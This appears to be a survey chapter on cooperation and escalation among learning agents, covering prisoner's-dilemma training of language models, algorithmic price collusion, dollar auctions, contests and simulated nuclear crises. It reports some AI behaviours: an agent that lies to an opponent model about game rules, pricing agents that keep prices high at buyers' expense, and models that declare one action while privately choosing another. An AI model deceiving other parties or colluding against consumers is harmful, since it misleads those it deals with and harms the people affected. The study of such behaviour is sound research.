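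Repeating the game can give the learner a reason to cooperate. Suppose the opponent plays tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. By defecting once, the learner gains 2 now but loses 3 in the next round, when it has to cooperate against a defection to restore mutual cooperation. Cooperating is therefore better if a payoff in the next round is worth more than two-thirds of the same payoff now.

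A learner can discover the benefit of cooperating only if its opponent already reciprocates. Early in training, both players may cooperate half the time, regardless of earlier moves. Defecting then increases a player's reward by 1.5 a round without reducing its later rewards, so both can learn to defect before either learns to reciprocate.

### Shaping what the opponent learns

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) traces this problem to Sandholm and Crites, who found in 1996 that small neural networks tended to end up always defecting in the repeated game. In 2018, Foerster and colleagues found the same with policy-gradient methods and proposed a remedy, learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA). A LOLA agent includes the opponent's next learning step in its own calculation, which makes it an early example of opponent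 shaping.

Shaping an opponent's learning does not increase cooperation in a single round. The opponent's learning step is proportional to −(1 + p), where p is the agent's probability of cooperating, so the more the agent cooperates, the faster the opponent learns to defect. In the repeated game, strategies can include replies to earlier moves, so an agent can make learning to cooperate more profitable for its opponent. Agents trained with LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness) learned tit-for-tat, but the compute the method requires grows with the square of the number of parameters, which rules it out for language models.

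Language models start out with cooperative habits learned from people, so Piche and colleagues first checked whether the models needed such a remedy. They trained several open models by self-play in three repeated games, with each player trained on its own reward. In the prisoner's dilemma, they called the actions A and B so that the models would not recognize the game. All the models ended up playing greedily.

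In another game, Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins. Each privately holds rock, paper or scissors, and the player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, while the other values it at 1. They exchange messages, then each proposes how many coins to take. If both ask for all ten, they get five each, worth an average of 27.5 per player. If the coins always go to whoever values them more, each player averages 50. The trained models reported their hands honestly and then asked for all ten coins.

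The remedy that Piche and colleagues adapted, Advantage Alignment, changes the policy-gradient update. As in the tic-tac-toe example, an action's advantage is how much better it turned out than expected. The new method replaces the agent's own advantage at time t with

A¹ₜ + βγA²ₜ × (discounted sum of A¹ over earlier rounds)

where A² is the opponent's advantage, γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the extra term. Suppose cooperating costs the agent 1 and gives the opponent 3, and set β and γ to 1. If the agent's earlier advantages add up to +2, the total is −1 + 3 × 2 = 5, so training encourages cooperation. If they add up to −2, the total is −7, and training discourages it. The agent learns to help an opponent when the game has been going well for it and to withhold help when it hasn't.

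The results in Trust-and-Split show why adding up the rewards is not enough:

| Agent trained on | Opponent trained on | Agent's reward | Opponent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | Own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed rewards | Summed rewards | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Summed rewards | Own reward | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Own reward | 26.2 | 30.0 |
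| Advantage Alignment | Summed rewards | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Agents trained on summed rewards did almost perfectly when paired with each other, but a greedy agent could easily exploit them. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment earned somewhat less joint reward but were harder to exploit, and they also exploited unconditional cooperators to some extent.

Piche and colleagues trained a new agent to maximize only its own reward against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, and it learned to cooperate. Against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to low reasoning effort, the same kind of agent learned to exploit its opponent, sometimes by telling the model that scissors beat rock. Ordinary reinforcement learning can therefore lead to cooperation, but only if the opponent rewards cooperation.

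The method is not reliable yet. Two of eight training runs still ended in greedy play, and all three attempts with a different model family failed. Training also requires access to the other player's advantages, which competing companies might not want to share.

### Cooperation from varied opponents

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents to cooperate without an explicit shaping term. The agents played prisoner's dilemmas of 100 rounds and could use the whole history of the current match. Half of an agent's matches were against another learner, and half were against simple players with five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible result of the previous round. Agents were not told whom they were facing, so they had to work it out from the play.

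Agents trained this way learned to cooperate with each other under two learning algorithms. They learned to defect if they trained only against another learner, or if they were given the opponent's identity at the start. The second result is more surprising because the extra information made the outcome worse for both agents.

Weis and colleagues explain the result in four steps, and tested the first three separately:

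1. Adaptation: an agent trained only against the simple players learned to identify its opponent and switch to a best response within a match.
2. Openness to extortion: the team froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to reward cooperation just enough to keep it going, while taking the larger share.
3. Mutual pressure: two extorting agents then trained against each other. Each pushed the other to cooperate more, first within matches and then through lasting changes to their networks.
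4. Cooperation: training with the mixed set of opponents combines these pressures. The simple players keep every agent adaptive, so the learners can keep influencing one another.

A simple extorter shows why the second step works. Suppose it cooperates 60% of the time after the other player cooperates, and never after a defection. An opponent that always cooperates earns 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 a round, while the extorter earns 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.8. But the opponent would earn only 1 a round in the long run by always defecting, and 1.7 by alternating between cooperation and defection. An adaptive opponent therefore cooperates, even though the extorter earns more. An agent already committed to defection could not be extorted or led into cooperation.

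This also helps explain why every run became greedy when Piche and colleagues removed the shaping term but kept earlier copies of the agent as opponents. Copies of one greedy learner give the agent little reason to adapt, whereas the random players give it more, because some reward cooperation and others don't. The evidence for the full explanation comes from only one game and small networks. The separate tests show that each step can happen, but not that the steps happen in this order during mixed training.

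### Changing the game around the players

Changing the rules can also give agents a reason to cooperate. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models in four social dilemmas under several mechanisms, with instructions to maximize their own points. Without any mechanism, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost all the time.

With repetition, the same players meet again. With reputation, players meet new partners but see how each has played before, and sometimes also how that partner's earlier partners played. With mediation, players can let a third party decide for them, following a plan everyone knows. With a contract, players agree in advance on payments that depend on what each does.

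Contracts and mediators can remove the dilemma. In the game at the start of this section, suppose a player who defects against a cooperator has to pay the victim 2.5. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 2.5 instead of 5, less than the 3 from cooperating. Cooperating against a defector earns 2.5 instead of 0, more than the 1 from defecting. A mediator can get a similar result by cooperating for both players if both delegate, and defecting for a player who delegates alone.

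Tewolde and colleagues scaled the average payoffs so that 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. They then simulated selection, in which the better-scoring models gradually replaced the others:

| Mechanism | Average payoff, all models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's play only | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, with earlier partners | 0.23 | – |
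| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Selection made cooperation rarer where it gave no advantage and much more common where it did. But selection only changed how common six fixed models were, without retraining them, so it is weaker evidence about what self-play would produce. Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller form of reputation can all support full cooperation among rational players, but universal defection remains an equilibrium under each.

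Reputation was less effective than the theory suggests. The models cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history, and they tended to cooperate more when future rounds became less likely. An agent that understood why reputation matters would do the opposite in both cases.

### Right answers and unchanged play

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tests the gap between knowing and acting more directly, using a game about shared disasters. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If the total is below 120 at the end, everyone loses their remaining units with probability r. If every player contributes an equal share of 20, each keeps the other 20 for certain. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40(1 − r) on average, so reaching the target is better for the group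 only when r is above one half.

Four of the five language models tested contributed about 20 units at every positive level of risk. Four of the five also contributed when the risk was zero and contributing could only waste money. When asked separately which plan was better, three of the models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite) were usually right and changed their answers with the risk, but their contributions hardly changed.

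Strong risk aversion could explain contributing when the risk is 10%, but not when it is zero. The instructions seem to matter more. When a neutrally worded prompt added that only the player's own payoff mattered, Claude's zero-risk contribution fell from 18.0 to 0.3 units and Gemini's from 19.9 to 1.4. This also helps reconcile the study with CoopEval, where models were told from the start to maximize their own points. The original prompt here did not specify what players should maximize, but described the target as one the group "must" reach. Even with the goal stated, only GPT-5.6 Luna went from contributing little at low risk (7.7 units) to contributing a full share at high risk (20.1).

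Some models also failed a clearer version of the spending test. Huynh and colleagues placed each model with five scripted partners who never contributed, so the target soon became impossible to reach and further contributions could not change the outcome. After that point, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna contributed at most 0.2 units per game, but Qwen3-235B contributed another 12.1 and Grok 4.20 another 11.1. The prompt did not show the running total, so arithmetic mistakes may explain some of these contributions.

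Good results in self-play can hide such weaknesses. Six copies of Gemini always reached the target, but the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games when one copy was replaced by Qwen, which usually stopped contributing in the last round. Selection within a single group of six favoured Qwen, because the player who contributes least keeps the most whatever happens to the group. In larger, randomly mixed populations, selection favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk.

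### Sellers that avoid a price war

Pricing is the best-known case of independent learners avoiding a mutual loss. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two sellers with similar products. The competitive price, meaning the equilibrium of a single round, is about 1.473, and the monopoly price, which maximizes their joint profit, is about 1.925. Their demand formula gives these profits per round:

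| | Other charges 1.925 | Other charges 1.473 |
|---|---|---|
| Charge 1.925 | 0.337, 0.337 | 0.118, 0.368 |
| Charge 1.473 | 0.368, 0.118 | 0.223, 0.223 |

With only these two prices, the sellers face a prisoner's dilemma. Buyers, who are not players in it, benefit when the sellers fail to cooperate. If both sellers charge the monopoly price, they sell about 23% less than at the competitive price.

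Each seller chose among 15 prices and remembered both prices from the previous round. It used Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated long-run profits for every price in every situation. After each round, the program updates one entry:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate for the next situation)

Here α is the learning rate and δ, set to 0.95, is the weight on the future. The sellers tried random prices at first, then did so less and less often. Learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds or more. Across the learning settings tested, the sellers earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would make. At one typical setting, the figure was 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four.

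Calvano and colleagues argue that the sellers had learned to punish price cuts. When the experimenters forced one seller to undercut the other for a single round, the other lowered its price too, and both usually returned to their old prices within five to seven rounds. The price cut lost money overall in more than 95% of cases. Profits were also close to the competitive level when the sellers had no memory or gave little weight to the future, as expected if the threat of punishment kept prices high.

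Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of sellers. They confirmed the high prices and the response to price cuts, but found much less support for punishment. In 960 pairs, forcing one seller to raise its price also made the other lower its price. In 914, the two sellers' rules led back to the same prices, or the same short cycle of prices, from every possible starting point. Calvano and colleagues had found nearly the same thing in 92% of their runs and read it as a robust return to cooperation. The return to the same prices could happen with or without punishment, but lowering a price after a rival raises its own is hard to explain as a way of deterring undercutting.

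A single price cut against a seller's fixed strategy usually lost money, but a search for the best possible plan found that it raised profit by 17.5% on average. The sellers had not found these plans because they had stopped experimenting. In five pairs trained until their strategies were stable, as in the original study, the best plan still raised profit by 10.4% on average. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) similarly shows in theory how high prices can lock in once experimentation ends.

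These sellers avoided a price war without learning that price wars are worth avoiding. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched them with a scripted seller that started at a cooperative price and would permanently punish any undercutting. Of the 2,048 trained sellers, 1,577 undercut it within four rounds. When the researchers paired sellers from different training runs, average prices fell from 67% to 13% of the way between the competitive and monopoly levels. The cooperation depended on which sellers had trained together.

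Self-play does not always lead to high prices. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites work in which Q-learning sellers do not collude if they experiment enough, and notes that there is no evidence that real sellers widely use Q-learning. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues tested seven standard algorithms in a market where the cheaper seller gets all the customers. After ten million rounds, 25 of 28 pairings had reached competitive prices.

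Whether language models kept prices high in the same market depended on how the researchers deployed them. Models that chose a price every round and saw all past prices, including the rival's, often kept prices high. Models that worked from summaries and set a range of probable prices every 25 rounds moved towards competition. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) adds that sellers with different degrees of patience find it harder to keep prices high, because the less patient one has more to gain by undercutting. Results from two identical sellers may therefore exaggerate the risk to buyers in a market where sellers differ.

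### What changes when players can stay out

Players in these games cannot leave for a safe payoff. Christoph Hauert and colleagues showed in 2002 that adding this option to a public-goods game, a prisoner's dilemma for groups, can make cooperation, defection and abstention follow one another in an endless cycle.

Suppose up to five people take part. Each can pay 1 into a pot, which the organizer triples and divides equally among everyone taking part, including those who paid nothing. Staying out earns 1 for certain, as does turning up and finding nobody else. With five participants, each unit paid in returns only 0.6 to the payer. With two, it returns 1.5, so paying is the better choice even for a selfish player. The cycle then goes as follows:

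1. When nearly everyone contributes, each earns 2, but a single free rider in a group of five earns 2.4. Free riding spreads.
2. When nearly everyone free rides, participants earn about 0. Staying out earns 1, so abstention spreads.
3. When nearly everyone abstains, most groups that do form have two members. Contributing then beats free riding whether the partner contributes (2 against 1.5) or not (0.5 against 0). Contributors replace free riders among the few participants, and other people start to join them.

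The exit option thus prevents the population from getting stuck in mutual defection. But it does not make people better off in the long run than they would be if they all stayed out. Under the replicator dynamics, the rule for gradual learning that produced closed loops in rock-paper-scissors, the share x of people who abstain changes according to

d(log x)/dt = 1 − average payoff

Over one full loop, x returns to its starting value, so the right-hand side must average zero. The population's average payoff over the loop is therefore exactly 1, the same as staying out. The higher payoffs when most people contribute only make up for the lower payoffs at other times.

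An agent that abstains when free riders are common and returns when contributors are common would pass the exit test, because it abstains only when doing so gives it a higher payoff. This holds only if abstaining is safe whatever the others do. In the collective-risk game, however, a player who contributes nothing can still lose everything if the group misses its target.

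## Bidding wars and other contests where the loser also pays

A bidder who never bids can't lose money, whatever the other bidders do. Bidding wars therefore have a safe option, which the collective-risk game lacks, but people often lose money in them anyway. Whether a learning agent takes that option depends largely on how it is rewarded during training. An agent rewarded for its own earnings has a reason to avoid losses, which an agent rewarded for finishing ahead of its rival may lack.

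### The dollar auction

*The Dollar Auction game* (Shubik, 1971) describes the original version of the $20 bidding war, with a prize of $1 instead of $20. Suppose bids rise in 5-cent steps, Ann has bid 95 cents, and Ben has bid 100. Ann loses 95 cents if she concedes, but only 5 cents if she bids 105 and Ben stops.

Whether Ann should raise depends on the chance, q, that Ben will stop. If she plans to concede should he bid again, then:

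conceding now pays −95
raising pays −5q − 105(1 − q) = 100q − 105

Raising is better if q is above 10%, because it adds 10 cents to Ann's bid in return for a chance of winning a dollar. The 95 cents she has already bid doesn't affect the comparison, since she pays it either way. The threshold is therefore the same at 20 cents as at 20 dollars, and a high price alone is no new reason for her to stop.

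This makes it harder to judge from spending whether an agent recognizes futility. A bidder who goes past a dollar may be making the best choice available at that point. The mistake may have been to enter the auction, or to overestimate the chance that the rival would stop.

Shubik recommended playing the dollar auction at a party with a large crowd, since people tend not to calculate until at least two bids are in. Conversable Economist's *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (2011) quotes his report that the two bidders often paid three to five dollars in total. That shows people can fall into the trap, but Shubik chose the conditions to encourage it.

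### A solution for bidders with known budgets

Fifteen years later, O'Neill showed in *International Escalation and the Dollar Auction* (1986) that careful bidders with limited budgets need not get into a bidding war. If both have $2.50 and bid in multiples of 5 cents, the first should open with 60 cents and the other should not bid.

It is easiest to check this by counting in nickels, so that the prize is 20 and each budget is 50. No bidder gains by adding 20 or more to their own bid, because that would cost at least as much as the prize. A bid of 50 ends the auction, because the rival can't go higher. The rest follows by working backwards:

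1. A bidder who has already bid 31 can jump to 50 for another 19, which is worth doing to win 20.
2. A rival below 31 should therefore give up when someone bids 31. A small raise would provoke the jump to 50, and going straight to 50 would cost the rival at least 20.
3. A bidder who has already bid 12 can jump to 31 for another 19. A rival who has not yet bid should therefore give up when someone opens with 12.
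4. The first bidder opens with 12 nickels, or 60 cents, and makes a profit of 40 cents.

With a budget of b steps and a prize of s steps, the opening bid is

(b − 1) mod (s − 1) + 1

where "mod" means the remainder after division. Here, 49 divided by 19 leaves 11, and adding 1 gives 12.

A small change in the budgets can greatly change the correct opening bid. If both bidders have $2.85, it is 95 cents, but if both have $2.90, it is 5 cents. Few real rivals know each other's budgets that precisely.

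O'Neill concludes that the dollar auction, unlike the prisoner's dilemma, is "not innately a trap" and that it exploits some irrationality in the bidders. *The Dollar Auction with Spiteful Players* (Waniek, Tran-Thanh and colleagues, 2017) describes two later results that make this conclusion less general. Leininger showed in 1989 that escalation can occur in equilibrium if bidders may randomize, and Demange showed in 1992 that it can also occur if they are unsure of each other's strength.

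O'Neill's strategy also assumes that the rival cares only about its own profit. *Spiteful Bidding in the Dollar Auction* (Waniek, Nieścieruk and colleagues, 2015) shows that a bidder who also values the other's losses can often win the prize while making an opponent who follows this strategy spend most of their budget.

### Whether endless bidding can be rational

O'Neill's argument works backwards from the largest affordable bid, so it has no starting point if bids are unlimited. *Rationality and Escalation in Infinite Extensive Games* (Lescanne, 2011) studies that case. If both bidders plan to stop at every turn, their plans are not an equilibrium, because Ann can win the dollar cheaply by bidding if Ben is certain to stop. Lescanne initially believed that these plans were an equilibrium, and changed his mind after failing to prove it with a computer proof checker.

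He identifies two equilibria instead. In one, Ann always continues and Ben always stops, and in the other they swap roles. At any turn, a bidder can justify a raise by expecting the other to stop from then on. If both keep reasoning this way, the bidding never ends, even though each raise is the right move in one of the two equilibria.

The weak point is that Ann must still expect Ben to stop, now and at every later turn, even after he has raised fifty times. Lescanne's definition of rationality does not require her to learn from her mistakes. A bidder who estimated q from Ben's past behaviour would eventually put it below 10% and concede.

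*Bubbles are rational* (Lescanne, 2018) argues that escalation is rational only for agents who believe that resources are endless, and that an outside observer can see it will end badly. The argument therefore shows that bidders can escalate without making an obvious mistake at any single step, but it gives little reason to expect good learners to do so.

Bidders can also escalate in an equilibrium where their beliefs are correct. Suppose each bidder has exactly a 10% chance of stopping at every turn. Raising and conceding are then equally good, so neither bidder can gain by changing strategy. The price goes above a dollar if twenty raises in a row follow the opening bid of 5 cents, which happens in 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of auctions.

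### The war of attrition

Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, analysed a continuous version of this contest, now called the war of attrition. Two animals display at each other until one gives up, and the other gets a prize worth V. Displaying lowers each animal's payoff by 1 per unit of time. Both display for as long as the loser lasts, so both lose the same amount from displaying.

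No fixed quitting time can be an equilibrium. If everyone planned to quit at time m, a contestant who stayed slightly longer would win every time. If m were more than V/2, quitting immediately would also be better, because each contestant would win only half the time and their average payoff would be negative.

The quitting time therefore has to be random. Let h be the rate at which the rival quits. Staying for a short time dt costs dt and wins V with probability h dt. Staying and quitting are equally good only if

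hV dt = dt, so h = 1/V

At this constant rate, the chance that a contestant is willing to last until time t is e^(−t/V), so planned quitting times follow an exponential distribution with mean V.

Every quitting time is equally good and quitting immediately earns 0, so the expected payoff is 0, the same as not entering. Even a contestant who never quits earns 0 on average, because it always wins V but waits an average of V for the rival to leave.

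The contest lasts until the first of the two quits, so the chance that it is still going at time t is

e^(−t/V) × e^(−t/V) = e^(−2t/V)

The contest lasts V/2 on average, so each contestant pays an average of V/2 and together they pay V, the full value of the prize. In about 13.5% (e⁻²) of contests, both pay more than V, so even the winner loses money.

Maynard Smith shows that this is an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that if everyone uses it, selection removes any rare alternative. But he notes that the contestants as a group would do better if contests lasted only a very short, random time.

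In this equilibrium, a learning agent has no reason to prefer quitting. If its rivals quit at the rate 1/V, every policy has the same average reward, so any differences in reward during training are noise. The agent can correctly value the contest at 0 and still fight for a long time. The time it has already spent doesn't matter, because a contestant who has paid 3V has the same prospects from then on as one who has just started.

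If rivals quit more slowly, leaving at once is better, and if they quit faster, never leaving is better. A learner that reacts strongly to its latest opponent could swing between the two, much as learners cycle in rock-paper-scissors.

A visible difference between the contestants can prevent the waste. Suppose the first to arrive always stays and the second always leaves at once. If each animal arrives first half the time, each earns V/2 on average and neither loses anything by waiting. Maynard Smith proves that such a rule can be stable even if arriving first has no effect on who would win a long contest. The opposite rule, in which the first to arrive leaves, is stable too.

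A self-play program that can see which role it has could learn either rule. It would then quit immediately in half its contests, but only because of a convention it shares with its training partners. If it played a program with the opposite convention, both would stay in some contests. Similarly, Calvano's sellers undercut each other when Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired them with sellers they hadn't trained with.

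### Giving up after falling behind

In some contests, spending more only improves the chance of winning. The standard model is the Tullock contest, in which a player who spends x against a rival who spends y wins with probability

p = xʳ / (xʳ + yʳ)

The exponent r sets how strongly spending affects the result. With r = 1, a player who spends twice as much as the rival wins two-thirds of the time. Both players pay what they spend, whoever wins.

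*On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies series of such battles with a single prize at the end. It proves that if r is at most 1 and the players maximize their own payoffs, their expected total spending is always below the value of the prize. In many of these contests, this is partly because players spend less after falling behind.

A best-of-three contest with r = 1 shows how this works. In a deciding third battle, the whole prize V is at stake for both players. In the second, the leader can win V immediately or fall back to a level contest worth V/4, so the battle is worth 0.75V to it. The trailing player can only gain that level contest, so the battle is worth 0.25V to it. Working backwards gives this equilibrium spending:

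| Battle | Score in battles | Leader spends | Trailing player spends |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0–0 | 0.164V | 0.164V |
| Second | 1–0 | 0.141V | 0.047V |
| Third, if needed | 1–1 | 0.25V | 0.25V |

The two players spend the same amount when the score is tied. The player who loses the first battle spends less than a third as much on the second as on the first, and wins it a quarter of the time. Total spending averages 64% of the prize.

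The player recognizes futility gradually, spending less as winning becomes less likely. Deng and colleagues show that in a tug-of-war, where a player wins by building a certain lead, the trailing player becomes almost completely discouraged as the gap grows. If the prize instead goes to the first player to win many battles in a row, a single victory ends the opponent's streak, so both keep fighting and total spending approaches the full value of the prize.

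### Selection by relative score

These results assume that players maximize their own payoffs, but in a small population, a strategy can also spread by lowering its rivals' scores. Maynard Smith's theory leaves out this effect because it assumes an infinite population, in which one contestant's actions don't noticeably change the average score of the others. *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size* (Schaffer, 1988) extends the theory to finite populations.

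*Evolutionary equilibrium in Tullock contests* (Hehenkamp, Leininger and Possajennikov, 2003) finds that evolutionarily stable players in these contests behave differently from players in a Nash equilibrium and can spend more than the prize is worth.

With two players, the calculation is short. When both spend x, a small increase by one raises its chance of winning at the rate r/(4x). A player who cares only about its own payoff increases its spending until the extra prize money just covers the cost:

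V × r/(4x) = 1, so x = rV/4

A player who wants to maximize its lead over the rival counts each gain in the chance of winning twice, because it also reduces the rival's chance:

2V × r/(4x) = 1, so x = rV/2

Selection by relative score therefore doubles spending:

| r | What each player maximizes | Each spends | Average payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Own payoff | 0.25V | 0.25V |
| 1 | Lead over the rival | 0.5V | 0 |
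| 1.5 | Own payoff | 0.375V | 0.125V |
| 1.5 | Lead over the rival | 0.75V | −0.25V |

In the last row, both players would be better off staying out. If only one does, its payoff rises from −0.25V to 0, but its rival wins the whole prize and makes 0.25V. The player that stayed out is now 0.25V behind its rival instead of level with it, so selection by relative score removes it.

The same formula covers players who put other weights on the rival's payoff. If each player adds *a* times the rival's payoff to its own, both spend (1 − *a*)rV/4. Setting *a* = −1 gives the relative score, and *a* = 0 gives ordinary selfishness. As *a* approaches 1, where players maximize the sum of their payoffs, spending falls towards zero. Milchtaich and Zahojay (2023), in *Altruism and Spite in Tullock Contest*, likewise find that mutual spite can only harm the contestants and mutual altruism can only help them.

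Relative scoring can have an even larger effect in the dollar auction. Waniek and colleagues show that if both bidders have $2.50 and care at least as much about the other's loss as about their own profit, the auction can end with the winner paying $2.50 for a dollar and the loser paying $1.50 for nothing. Each is then $1.50 worse off. If they care equally about both, they are indifferent between this outcome and neither having bid, because the difference between their payoffs is zero in both cases.

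Relative selection can also make players more willing to enter a contest. *Evolutionary equilibrium in contests* finds that when entry is costly, players under relative selection enter more often and spend more than they would in a Nash equilibrium. *Evolutionary determinants of war* (Konrad and Morath, 2013) finds that in small groups, relative selection leads players to reject a wider range of peaceful divisions in favour of violent conflict.

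### When population-based training rewards costly wins

Population-based training selects this way when it compares the scores of agents that have played each other and copies the higher scorers. Training each agent on its own reward does not, and neither does adding best responses to a population, as PSRO does. Many systems both train agents on their own rewards and copy the successful ones, and these two processes can favor different strategies.

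The number of agents matters too. Suppose each of N agents plays a Tullock contest against every other agent, and selection compares their average scores. An agent that spends more lowers the score of each rival in only one of that rival's N − 1 contests. The stable level of spending is then

x = (rV/4) × N/(N − 1)

Spending is double the Nash level with two agents, 25% above it with five, and 1% above it with 100. At r = 1.5, agents lose money on average only in populations of two or three, and they break even in a population of four. Spending should therefore escalate little beyond the Nash level in a large population where agents are compared by their averages over many opponents.

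A large population does not help if the copying rule simply picks the higher scorer in each match. The prize winner scores higher unless it spent at least V, the value of the prize, more than the loser. Selection therefore favours winning almost regardless of how much the agent spends. Ranking agents by win rate is even worse because it ignores spending. Such a ranking is harmless in chess, where winning is the whole purpose, but could be a serious mistake in a contest where the winner can spend more than the prize is worth.

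Sano (2009), in *Imitative Learning in Tullock Contests*, questions whether real players would keep imitating winners when doing so can leave them worse off than staying out. This is a good objection for people, who can notice their losses, but an automated copying rule has no such check unless a designer adds one. Adding an agent that never enters wouldn't be enough, because it would rank below the entrants it played. The rule would need an absolute standard, such as refusing to copy any agent that loses money on average.

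These are predictions from theory. Hehenkamp and colleagues analysed which strategies are stable under selection, without training learning agents to play the contest.

### Learning from one's own earnings

Learners that judge strategies by their own earnings have a much better guarantee. *Repeated Dollar Auctions* (Waniek, Tran-Thanh and Michalak, 2016) studies a bidder who plays many auctions against the same opponent and chooses a bidding strategy before each one. The paper's method makes the bidder's regret per auction fall to zero, so in the long run the bidder earns about as much as the best single strategy would have.

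If the available strategies include never bidding, the best of them earns at least 0. A bidder with vanishing regret therefore can't keep losing money on average, however the opponent plays. The guarantee covers only long-run averages, so heavy early losses and occasional later bidding wars are still possible.

The method also makes quitting easier to learn. A bidder that goes up to 95 cents and then concedes knows what would have happened if it had stopped at 5 cents, 15 cents or any of its other earlier bids. Waniek and colleagues use this to update the estimates for all those strategies at once. Guan and colleagues' language models, which never refused a puzzle, did not get this kind of feedback about stopping earlier.

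A bidder who stops at 5 cents, though, doesn't find out whether the rival would have conceded at 10. An agent that becomes cautious too early may therefore never discover that some rivals give up easily.

Waniek and colleagues' results are proofs, while *Equilibrium Computation in Multi-Stage Auctions and Contests* (Pieroth, Kohring and Bichler, 2023) reports an experiment with self-play. The researchers trained neural networks with policy-gradient methods, including PPO, on games such as auctions that sell several items in turn and elimination contests, in which players must get through early rounds to compete for the final prize. The networks learned strategies close to equilibrium in a wide range of versions of these games. The researchers also developed an algorithm to check how much a player could gain by switching to another strategy.

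This is good evidence that ordinary self-play doesn't have to produce reckless spending in contests. But all these games have a small, fixed number of stages, so they don't test whether an agent can get out of an open-ended series of raises. Equilibrium play can also still be wasteful, as the war of attrition shows.

### Agents trained on human bids

Ferraz and Houf (2026), in *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, ran a live version of the dollar auction with 1,395 people, each paired with another person or an AI agent. The 1,033 pairs each played 30 rounds for a prize of 100 points per round, with bids rising in steps of 5. Either player could raise at any time, including the one already ahead, but only the player behind could concede. Both then paid their final bids.

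Bidding often escalated. In the typical pair, the closing price averaged 50 points over the 30 rounds. It averaged more than the prize in 14.2% of pairs and at least twice the prize in 3.8%.

The researchers trained two agents on about 104,000 actions from 206 pairs of people. One imitated typical human play, while the other learned from the same records but gave more weight to decisions from rounds that had gone well for the player. Neither agent trained by self-play or continued learning during the experiment.

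The median price was lower by 9.3% of the prize against either agent than between two people. But both players finished with positive earnings in only 5.1% of pairs with an agent, compared with 14.9% of human pairs.

Part of the explanation is that a moderate price isn't low enough. If the price is P and the loser stops one step behind, the two players together earn

100 − P − (P − 5) = 105 − 2P

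This is positive only if P is below 52.5, and even then one player may take all the profit. Some human pairs avoided the problem through an unspoken agreement to take turns winning at low prices. If they alternated wins at 5 points, with the other player not bidding, each would average 47.5 points a round.

The agents had little chance to learn a truce, because only 28 of the 206 pairs in their training data finished with both players ahead. The second agent also judged each decision by the result of that round, whereas a truce requires giving up one round to benefit in later ones. Both agents were designed never to concede when only one step behind. This made cooperation even harder, because a person could not win at 5 points and had to raise again while already ahead.

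Over 30 rounds, the agent trained on successful decisions earned an average of 171 points, but its median result was a loss of 85. The imitating agent lost 12 points on average and had a median loss of 102. In a typical match, both did worse than an agent that conceded every round without bidding, which would have finished with 0. By this measure they failed the exit test, although part of the failure came from the rule against conceding when one step behind.

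The people had a weaker incentive to stop than the rules of the auction suggest. Ferraz and Houf paid them a bonus for a positive final balance but deducted nothing for a negative one, so someone far below zero near the end could keep bidding at no real cost. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how these agents compare with people than about how much either would lose with real money at stake.

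People's beliefs about their opponent also mattered. For the same actual opponent, telling people that it was or might be human raised the median price by 6.7% of the prize, while telling them that it was or might be an AI trained to play optimally lowered it by 8.8%. Simply calling the opponent "an AI" had no detectable effect.

The descriptions mainly changed how often people raised when they were ahead, not how often they responded when behind. Ferraz and Houf suggest that competing against an optimal machine may make these raises look futile. They could not test this directly because they asked people about their opponent only after the last round.

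## Language-model agents in simulated crises and other escalating competition

The bidding agents that Ferraz and Houf tested had learned from thousands of human bids. A language model can start playing an escalating contest from a written description, without any such practice. Several research teams have put models in charge of countries in a simulated military crisis, where escalating means using more force instead of paying more money. Others have had models compete for a shared budget or calendar.

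*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the full results of the 21 simulated nuclear crises in which no model ever made a concession. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total.

### How the crisis game worked

The models led two fictional nuclear powers that loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One has more nuclear warheads and the other has the larger army. Each turn went as follows:

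1. Each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move.
2. It announced what it intended to do, then privately chose an action, which could be different.
3. The simulation revealed both actions at the same time. Territory shifted towards the side that had used more force, and fighting wore down both sides' forces.
4. Each nuclear-level action had a 5% to 15% chance of an accident, which replaced it with an option one to three steps more forceful. Only the side that had the accident knew about it.

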